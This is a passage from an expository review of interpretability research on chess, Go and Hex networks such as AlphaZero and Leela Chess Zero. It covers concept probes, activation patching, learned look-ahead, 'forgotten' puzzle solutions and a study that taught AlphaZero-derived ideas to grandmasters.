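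The likely explanation is that the two programs search differently. In the middle of an exchange of queens, one side is briefly a queen ahead. Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over, so its formula doesn't need to account for the pending capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway and rely on the network's evaluation, so that evaluation has to account for the coming capture of the other queen. The probe's output apparently reflected the pending capture, which Stockfish's score left out.

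This hypothesis concerns only a handful of positions, but McGrath and colleagues say that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried, not a striking example they had searched for. The pattern of errors also makes a purely accidental match less likely. If the probe were relying on some quirk of the data, there would be no obvious reason for it to fail in 12 positions that a chess player would immediately group together.

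### Piece values

The probes show what is in the activations but not how it bears on the network's verdict. To connect the two, McGrath and colleagues went the other way and tried to predict the value network's output, v, from human concepts. They started with the five differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens:

v̂ = tanh(w_P·d_P + w_N·d_N + w_B·d_B + w_R·d_R + w_Q·d_Q + b)

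Each d is the player's number of that piece minus the opponent's, each w is a fitted weight, and tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and +1. Dividing a weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns. If the fit gave 0.2 for a pawn and 1.0 for a rook (invented figures), a rook would be worth five pawns. With b at zero, v̂ would be tanh(0.2) = 0.20 for a player one pawn ahead and tanh(1.0) = 0.76 for a player one rook ahead.

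After 128,000 training steps, the fitted values were close to those used in the plain count and in chess books, although nobody had programmed those values into AlphaZero.

McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material and space (room for the pieces in the centre) gained measurable weight first, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but became important only from about 32,000, which matches the order Kramnik inferred from the games. Imbalance ended with a weight close to zero. The probes could not detect it in the last layer either, so it probably does not contribute directly to the final evaluation.

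The piece values show that AlphaZero's judgements agree with human ones on average, but they are weaker evidence about how it reaches those judgements. An extra rook usually wins, so any good evaluator should produce similar weights, whatever it calculates internally. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) found that Stockfish's hand-written formula and its neural network also give values close to the textbook ones.

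### Words from Go commentary

Go has many terms that players use confidently but can't easily define with a formula. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used people's written comments on particular moves instead. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteer reviewers had annotated for other players, and used the 9,524 played on full-size boards, which had 458,182 comments. For each of 30 common Go terms, they trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained the term. They did the same for 60 ordinary words as a control.

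They tested two networks: one trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games, and ELF OpenGo, an open-source program trained by reinforcement learning in the manner of AlphaGo Zero. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
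|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | established corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | repeated recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | toward the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

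The Go terms were more predictable than the control words, by a margin that would arise by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. They were also more predictable from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one of the same design. Low scores for words like "up" are unsurprising, because people also use them in ways unrelated to Go.

"Eye" and "atari" score lower than one would expect for such basic ideas, probably because reviewers' comments often don't mention an eye that both players can see, and sometimes discuss things that never happened in the game. When Tomlin and colleagues used fixed rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board itself, the average scores rose to 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo. Both networks represented these patterns in their early layers, while the words from the comments were easiest to predict from later ones. Tomlin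 and colleagues suggest that the words correspond to more abstract ideas.

These results also show that a probe can detect something correlated with a concept rather than the concept itself. The best-predicted control word was "opponents", at 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms, though no one would say that ELF OpenGo has a concept of that word. Tomlin and colleagues think that such words tend to occur alongside particular Go situations, which the probe detects. The same could be true of "joseki", "pincer" and "fuseki". Reviewers use all three mostly in the opening, so a probe could predict them fairly well just by detecting that the board is nearly empty.

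The scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97. Reviewers use some words more consistently than others, which makes those words easier to predict and would produce a high correlation even if the networks had little in common. The correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that imitation and self-play lead to the same concepts.

McGrath and colleagues face the same problem in chess. Testing the probe on new positions shows that whatever it relies on still works there, but something that merely correlates with the concept in one set of human games will usually correlate with it in another.

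### King safety in a Stockfish network

Since 2020 Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions. Its developers train the network on positions that chess engines have already scored, whereas AlphaZero learned by self-play. Version 14.1 still included Stockfish's hand-written evaluation formula, so Pálsson and Björnsson could compare the network and the formula on the same 100,000 positions, from data that Leela Chess Zero generated.

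Researchers probed the network at its input and after its first hidden layer. The probes detected every concept better after the layer than at the input. The improvement differed most between "winnable", which lowers the evaluation of endgames that are hard to win, and space. The probe score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the score for space hardly improved.

King safety was hard to detect inside the network and accounted for only 1.9% of the variation in its evaluations, compared with 8.6% for the hand-written formula. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has learned a different and better way to evaluate king safety. They looked at positions where the network and the formula disagreed about which side was clearly ahead. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network's evaluations of these attacks were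 more realistic.

A low score can mean that the concept was badly defined rather than that the network lacks it. This matters for AlphaZero too, because McGrath and colleagues took their definitions of king safety and threats from Stockfish. They measured agreement with Stockfish's formulas, and its formula for king safety is not the same as a grandmaster's idea of it.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson found that the accuracy of linear probes was a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance for playing well, so a high score can mislead. They trained versions of Stockfish's network, each without any positions that showed a certain concept, such as only one side having a pair of bishops. They then played the versions against each other to measure how much weaker each had become. For comparison, they included a concept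 that should be worthless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares.

A correct answer inside the network may not reach its output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found many chess puzzles that a Leela Chess Zero network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. Probes alone can't detect this, which is why *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of the board game Hex, combined them with behavioural tests.

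### Concepts that nobody chose

Probing, like searching for known joseki, can only find what researchers thought to look for. In most of McGrath and colleagues' charts, the scores stopped rising after about the tenth layer. The second half of the network must be doing something, perhaps choosing moves or calculating features that their 209 concepts didn't include.

The researchers looked for features using a method that needs no list of concepts. It approximates a layer's activations as weighted sums of a small number of recurring patterns, in this case 36 per layer. Some patterns made sense. One in the first layer showed short diagonal moves, and one in the third appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

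*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a fixed list of concepts can leave out. In one test, Anthropic's language model Fable 5 explained chess moves in two ways. The first used probes for 21 preset concepts in a Leela Chess Zero network and based the explanation on the five that ranked highest. The second combined board properties into new motifs. On a measure of how well the explanations generalised, the preset concepts scored 0.051, barely above the baseline of 0.031, and the discovered motifs scored 0.296. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the model first had to translate the preset-concept explanations into computer code, and those it couldn't translate scored zero. Still, in the published example, the preset-concept explanation mentioned only that a knight stood in the centre, while the other combined material, king safety and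 attacking pressure.

### Unfamiliar starting positions

McGrath and colleagues used a fixed set of positions from human games, so a change in the score must come from the network and not from a change in the games it plays. But this leaves open whether the network's concepts hold up in positions unlike those in human games. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) recommends testing on positions that resemble those the program would actually encounter. This is sensible for finding out which concepts a network has learned, but finding out where those concepts fail requires testing on positions it would be unlikely to encounter.

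*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used Chess960 for this. Chess960 has nearly the same rules as ordinary chess, but the pieces behind the pawns start in a random arrangement, so memorised openings are useless. Strong players annotated 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The researchers fitted three kinds of probe to a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its developers trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games, so it did not learn by self-play.

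The table gives the results for the most accurate kind of probe, a sparse set of weights that ranks positions with the concept above positions without it.

| Concept | Fitted and tested on standard chess | Fitted on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Fitted and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
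| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop on Chess960 as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. But in their own figures, the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all six concepts and three kinds of probe, and averages 7.6. If guessing would get 50%, the probes in the table keep about three quarters of their advantage over guessing. Part of the drop may also be unrelated to the network, because the standard positions came from an existing test collection and different people selected and labelled the Chess960 ones.

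Fitting the probes on Chess960 itself didn't reliably help. Lomasov and colleagues suspect these positions are harder for the network to interpret. There may also have been too few positions (240) to fit a probe to 1,024 activations.

They also found that probe scores for the concepts were highest in early layers, at up to about 85%, and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They call the later representations "alien". But they report no probes of the raw input or of an untrained network, so the high early scores might reflect how easy the concepts are to read from the board itself. Human concepts also don't always fade with depth. AlphaZero's late layers lost some of Stockfish's concepts, but the mate threat and the plain material balance became clearer.

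In Chess960, the network's play worsens far more than the probes' scores do. Its rating falls from about 2750 in standard chess to nearly amateur level. A network can apparently keep much of what a probe detects as "knight outpost" or "control of the centre" and still choose bad moves.

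## Whether the network acts on the concepts it represents

Probes can't show whether a network uses a concept to choose its moves, but two other kinds of test can help. In a behavioural test, researchers give the program positions where the correct move depends on the concept. This requires no access to the network's activations, but a program can pass without using the concept, for example because its search tries the right move and finds that it wins. In an intervention, researchers change some of the network's activations and measure how its choice of move changes. This shows that those activations affect the move, but researchers still have to show that they represent the concept rather than something else.

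### Paired tests in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White the left edge to the right. There are no captures and no draws. In the simplest useful pattern, the bridge, two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them, and filling either cell joins the pieces. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

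*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* describes tests of nine such concepts in a program trained by AlphaZero's method on a 9-by-9 board. Most are connecting patterns like the bridge. Two concern cells that a player should avoid because filling them wastes a move. A dead cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead.

The researchers tested each concept in two ways, at 21 points in training. To test representation, they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with the same pieces scattered, and fitted linear probes to each layer. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board with the same random shuffle, which keeps all the information but makes the boards meaningless as Hex positions. A concept's score is how much more accurate the probe is on the original boards than on the shuffled ones.

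To test whether the network uses a concept, the researchers built 100 boards on which the result depends on that concept. For the bridge, they connected both ends to Black's edges and gave White a chain that would win if it broke through. White then fills one of the bridge's two empty cells, and Black loses unless it fills the other. Dead and captured cells offer no winning move to find, so in those tests the program continued the game against itself and passed the test if it never filled the useless cell.

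By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead and captured cells, wasting moves in 25% of the tests, and the probes' scores for these concepts were lower too. Training rewards only the result, so a wasted move isn't penalized when the game is already decided. The wasted moves therefore don't show whether the program lacks these concepts or just has no reason to apply them.

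The behavioural tests and the probes differed most clearly in timing. The program's behaviour began to improve about halfway through training, before the probes' accuracy did, so for a while the program acted as if it had a concept that probes could barely find in its network. The full program with search also began passing the behavioural tests before the policy network alone. According to the researchers, the search finds the right reply first, and the network then absorbs the concept as it learns to copy the search.

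The behavioural tests for connecting patterns all require the program to stop an opponent who is about to complete a winning chain, so a program might pass by following that one rule. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, but reply that the scores differ somewhat between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern matters. They also ran no interventions, so they didn't show that failing to recognise a concept on a given board causes a mistake on that board.

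### Activation patching

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used interventions to test whether Leela Chess Zero represents the move that the player will make after the opponent's reply. They turned off the search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the policy network.

This Leela network is a transformer, the design that most language models use. It keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists in 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head calculates a weight that controls how much information passes from one to the other. The network learned from games that an earlier Leela model had played against itself using search.

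In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so rook to h4 is the third move. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should need information about h4 before the rook moves there.

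Activation patching tests this as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability p of the correct move.
2. Make a corrupted copy of the position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that makes the correct move fail. In this puzzle the change is on h6.
3. Run the network on the corrupted position and save its activations.
4. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but at one square in one layer, replace the activations with the saved ones. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
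5. Record the new p and calculate how far the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.
6. Repeat for every square and layer.

A large fall means that the network needed information held in that square, at that layer, to find the correct move. If p starts at 50%, the log odds are 0, and a fall of 1.88 lowers p to 1 / (1 + e^1.88), or 13%.

The method depends on choosing the corruption well. If the two positions differ greatly, almost every activation differs and the result is not specific to looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore kept only changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice of move and hardly any on that of a smaller, weaker Leela network. They also filtered 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, keeping the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and the weaker network did not.

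In early layers, patching had the largest effect on the corrupted square, the only place where the two inputs differ. In late layers, it had the largest effect on the destination of the first move, which the output stage uses to calculate that move's probability. In the middle layers, patching the destination of the third move had an unusually large effect. Jenner and colleagues found that patching this square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, while the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

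This result by itself could mean only that the network recognises a familiar mating pattern around h4, without working out any sequence of moves. Jenner and colleagues therefore tried to trace where the information goes. One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. They set the single attention weight connecting those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

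They also found heads whose weights follow the way a piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. Blocking the flow of information from that square in the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces had little effect. A general pattern around the square would not easily explain this, because the drop depends on which piece will move there.

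Finally, a probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network. This result applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line. Jenner and colleagues don't suggest that the network looks ahead in every position, and they don't fully explain how it looks ahead when it does.

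### How far the look-ahead extends

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. The fifth move's destination also affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh move, which comes after three replies by the opponent, appears to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes predicted its destination poorly, but better than in an untrained network.

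The effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move went to a different square. When the first three moves all went to different squares, no single head stood out. The fifth move had a strong effect after two such captures in a row, but almost none when it landed on the square the opponent had just moved to.

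In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply goes to the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there, compared with 47% of the unfiltered puzzles. Their results, including the earlier averages, are therefore strongest for sacrifices, and the network may handle quieter sequences in other ways.

Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play. Corrupting the squares that matter for one line often made the network switch to the other. So more than one line can influence the network's choice, but this doesn't show that the network compares them systematically, as a search would.

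The network represents the opponent's moves, but it is unclear whether it uses them to choose its own. Probes could predict the destinations of the second and fourth moves, which are the opponent's, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they were separate from the squares of the player's own moves. The network may use the information indirectly, in ways that patching one square at a time would miss. The information may also be unnecessary, since the opponent's reply in these puzzles is usually obvious.

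### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Even when look-ahead works, the network doesn't always play the move that look-ahead supports. In a paper first posted in August 2025 and since revised, Sandmann and colleagues examined which moves the same Leela network would play if it stopped partway. They set the contributions of all layers after a chosen one to zero and passed the result to the normal output stage. The resulting moves are meaningful. In a tournament between the shortened networks, the rating rose from 351 with no layers to 1,082 after layer 10 (layers are numbered 0 to 14) and 2,268 for the full network.

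Sandmann and colleagues then applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to the Lichess puzzles. The full network solved 23,601 of the puzzles that passed. In another 8,648, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move was the top choice after some earlier layer but not in the final output. To make sure the network could follow the solution, they included only puzzles in which it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when it reached the position before that move.

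In one of them, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen, written Qxf1+ (Q stands for queen, R for rook, x for a capture and + for check). The table shows the move probabilities at three depths. The last column gives the value network's estimate of Black's chance of winning after each move.

| Move | After layer 12 | After layer 13 | Final output | Estimated chance of winning |
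|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxf1+ | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| Qc8 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Qd7 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.2% |
| Rd7 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% | 0.3% |

The last two layers replace a forced win with quiet retreats, all of which lose. The value network evaluates the position correctly after the capture is played, but the policy network has to select a move before then.

A correct move in an early layer may be luck. In this position, Qxf1+ was already the top choice after layer 0, at 46%, when the network had had almost no chance to calculate. Early layers tend to favour captures. Qxh2+, another capture with check, loses, but it also had a high probability through most of the layers and was still at 23% after layer 11. Layer 12 cut it to 3% and raised Qxf1+ from 60% to 88%. A preference for captures with check wouldn't separate the two moves. Layer 12 also contains the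 head that carries information back from the third move.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the example, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the final probability of Qxf1+ from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore still raised the probability of the right move in the final output, but something else outweighed it.

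#### A preference for safe play

The solutions to 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and most begin with a check or a capture. In 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safety, which they measured for each layer as

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c after m − c before m)

π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and c is one of Stockfish's hand-written concepts, such as king safety. Suppose a layer gives 80% probability to a retreat that improves king safety by 10 points and 20% to an attack that reduces it by 30. The average change in king safety is then Δc = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so this layer's moves tend to make the king slightly safer. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's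 threats.

To test whether this preference causes the mistakes, the researchers changed it. They calculated the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations most increases Δc in the final output, averaged over ordinary positions, and then moved the activations the opposite way. The best setting, in layer 13, reduced the network's emphasis on countering the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. Moving the activations in random directions helped far less.

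This is good evidence that a cautious tendency contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the change uncovers solutions the network had already found, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices or forcing moves, so making the network more aggressive should help even when no layer had found the solution.

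#### What search changes

These are failures of the policy network alone, whereas the full engine also uses search. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles to see what training targets it would produce. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, so the targets were right. They infer that positions like these almost never came up in training. A preference for safety that works in ordinary games would then go uncorrected in the rare positions where it fails.

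With enough visits, the full engine also solves forgotten puzzles, but the last layer slows it down. The search bonus for a move is proportional to the probability the policy network gives it. In the example, the fall from 88.3% to 5.8% makes the bonus for Qxf1+ about 15 times smaller at the same number of visits. Once the search tries the capture, the value network rates it as almost certainly winning, which should attract more visits. On puzzles the network already solves, the last layer helps the search, so removing it would not be a clear improvement.

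### Tracing a decision through sparse features

Patching a square changes everything the network has stored there, which may include several concepts. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the calculations of a newer Leela network, BT4, into smaller parts. They trained substitutes that approximate each layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large set. They derived the features from the network's activations rather than from a list of human concepts, and worked out afterwards what each one meant.

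Many features were easy to describe. One marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. In sample positions, 99.3% of its activations were on such squares, but it was active on only 23.8% of all such squares. The description is therefore too broad, and other features may cover the remaining cases.

Lin and colleagues examined one position in detail. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network, without search, gives this move only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%. The checkmate works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, while a black knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7 from defending that square. The researchers changed the features for each of these facts:

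- Cutting the links that carry the bishop's influence from d3 to h7, in three features, lowered the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 23.4%.
- Copying the rook-defence feature from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, lowered it to 9.3%.

Both changes have the effect a chess player would expect. A stronger intervention on the bishop features reduced the probability to 0.7%, but that number overstates their normal role because the intervention did more than remove them. Adding −1 times a feature's contribution removes the feature. This intervention added −2 times the contribution, which pushed the activations in the opposite direction.

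White's own pawn on g2 plays no part in the checkmate, but removing it raised the probability the network gave the checkmate by 62 percentage points, to 91.7%. Deleting the feature that detects this pawn had nearly the same effect, raising the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations around g2. The pawn clearly affects the network's output, but their account of how it does so is less secure, because changing the later features they identified moved the probabilities of the candidate moves by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

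They also compared the features behind the network's top two moves in many positions. The two moves' sets of 100 most influential features overlapped by about 7% on average (shared features divided by all features in either set). This fits Cruz's finding that the network can consider more than one line.

### Causal and correlational support

| Concept | Network | Evidence of representation | Evidence of use |
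|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own future moves | Leela | Probes | Interventions in thousands of puzzles |
| The opponent's replies | Leela | Probes | No clear direct effect |
| A bishop's or rook's control of a square | Leela BT4 | Sparse features | Interventions in one position |
| Connecting patterns | Hex program | Probes | Behavioural tests |
| Dead and captured cells | Hex program | Probes, with lower scores | Behavioural tests, partly failed |
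| Material, mobility, king safety and threats | AlphaZero | Probes | Correlation with the value network's output |
| Ko, eyes and other Go terms | ELF OpenGo | Probes | None |

The concepts with the best causal support are concrete ones, such as where a piece will go next or which squares it controls. For the broad ideas that fill chess and Go books, the evidence is still mostly correlational. (Researchers have also looked at how Go networks represent circular groups, a case that comes up later.)

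King safety is the closest to an exception, because Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's moves by steering against it. But they chose the steering direction for its effect on the final move probabilities, so steering was bound to change how safely the network plays, even if the direction doesn't correspond to anything in the network that measures king safety. A more direct test would first find a direction that tracks king safety across many positions, then shift the activations along it so that a safe king registers as exposed. If the network uses that information, it should choose defensive moves more often.

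## Machine strategies that people did not have

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. That version of AlphaGo had first learned from human games, as had AlphaGo Master, which beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie three games to none in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes Ke's conclusion from the strength of such programs that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months after Ke's match, AlphaGo Zero, trained only by self-play, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11.

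### Why strangeness is not enough

A move that no human would play may be a deep idea, or it may be a trick that works only because the network misjudges the resulting position. In self-play, the opponent has the same network and so misjudges it too. Suppose a sacrifice is unsound, but the only refutation is a kind of move that the network never considers. The side that sacrifices usually wins, the value network correctly learns to predict this, and the training games look the same as they would if the sacrifice were sound.

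A better test is whether the idea transfers, meaning that a different player can adopt it and do better against different opponents. Adoption alone is not enough, because a trick can spread to new players and still depend on one opponent's flaws, as happened when people copied an attack that beats KataGo. AlphaZero's wins against Stockfish show that its play as a whole works against a program with a very different design, but they are weak evidence for any single idea in it.

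If people fail with a machine's strategy, that is weak evidence against it, because a sound sacrifice may need 20 precise follow-up moves that a person may not find. Success doesn't prove the strategy sound either, since a bad idea can win games until opponents learn the refutation. But a trick that depends on one network's errors should stop working when neither player is that network.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

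Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people didn't have and teach them to chess grandmasters. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. McGrath and colleagues had looked in the network for each concept on a list of human concepts. Working without such a list, Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a vector v, with one number for each activation in a layer, and looked for vectors that could explain AlphaZero's choice of plan.

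The search provides the data. From any position, it produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it examined and rejected. The researchers looked for the v with the smallest Σ|vᵢ| such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activations after t moves of a rejected line. If the plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version also has to rule that out, for instance by requiring the left side to exceed the right side by at least 1.

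In an invented example, a layer has two activations. After one move they are (1, 3) in the preferred line and (1, 1) in the rejected line. After two moves they are (2, 4) and (3, 2). The differences are (0, 2) and (−1, 2), and the smallest vector whose dot product with each difference meets the margin of 1 is v = (0, 0.5). This vector gives weight only to the second activation, which is higher in the preferred line after each move.

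A single pair of lines is consistent with many possible vectors, most of them meaningless. Schut and colleagues therefore added rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves. They skipped pairs in which the search rated both lines about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

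Schut and colleagues searched two late layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than human games did. In layer 19, the activations for AlphaZero's games had 8,269 independent directions and those for grandmasters' games had 7,857, although the raw inputs were about equally varied. The researchers take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. That is possible, but the network may represent positions from its own games in more detail only because it trained on nothing else.

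#### Two filters

The researchers first filtered the vectors by teachability. For each vector, they collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the vector separated the preferred line from a rejected one. As a student, they used an earlier copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

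In the published examples, students learned the concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Filtering out concepts that students could not learn this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector as a weighted sum of the main directions in the activations for human games, then did the same with the directions for AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Out of every 1,000 candidate vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

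Neither filter rules out a strategy that rests on an error in AlphaZero's evaluation. The student is an earlier version of the teacher, AlphaZero, with the same design and kind of training, and it is scored on its agreement with the teacher. If AlphaZero favoured a sacrifice because of such an error, the student could learn to favour it too. The novelty filter would also let the sacrifice through, since an error peculiar to AlphaZero is novel.

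### The grandmaster study

Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles took part as students. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

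| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though one only slightly. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Eight concepts produced gains and two produced losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Since each change is a whole number of puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain is still more than twice that size, so it probably isn't pure luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

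The paper describes no control group that took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but they acknowledge that with about a dozen in each, one test could easily have been harder. They also acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. They consider this less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious ideas, but someone who scores 0 out of 12 could still gain a lot just from finding out what sort of answer AlphaZero gives. The researchers could have controlled for this by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, much as they did with the student networks. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

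The scoring is a bigger problem than the sample for the test of transfer. The grandmasters got credit for agreeing with AlphaZero, and a person can learn to predict a program's moves whether they are good or bad. The study shows that AlphaZero's ideas can probably pass to a different kind of player, but not whether they help against different opponents. Testing that would have required the grandmasters to play these positions out against someone other than AlphaZero, before and after the lessons.

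### A queen for two smaller pieces

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings out a bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero preferred to move the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5.

In AlphaZero's continuation, Black attacks the bishop with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had picked. Each side has used one extra move, so the position is the same as after 9.Be3 except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. Black castles, and an exchange on d4 leaves White's queen there. Black then moves a knight to g4, exposing the queen to a black bishop. White captures the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop take the queen, and then takes the bishop.

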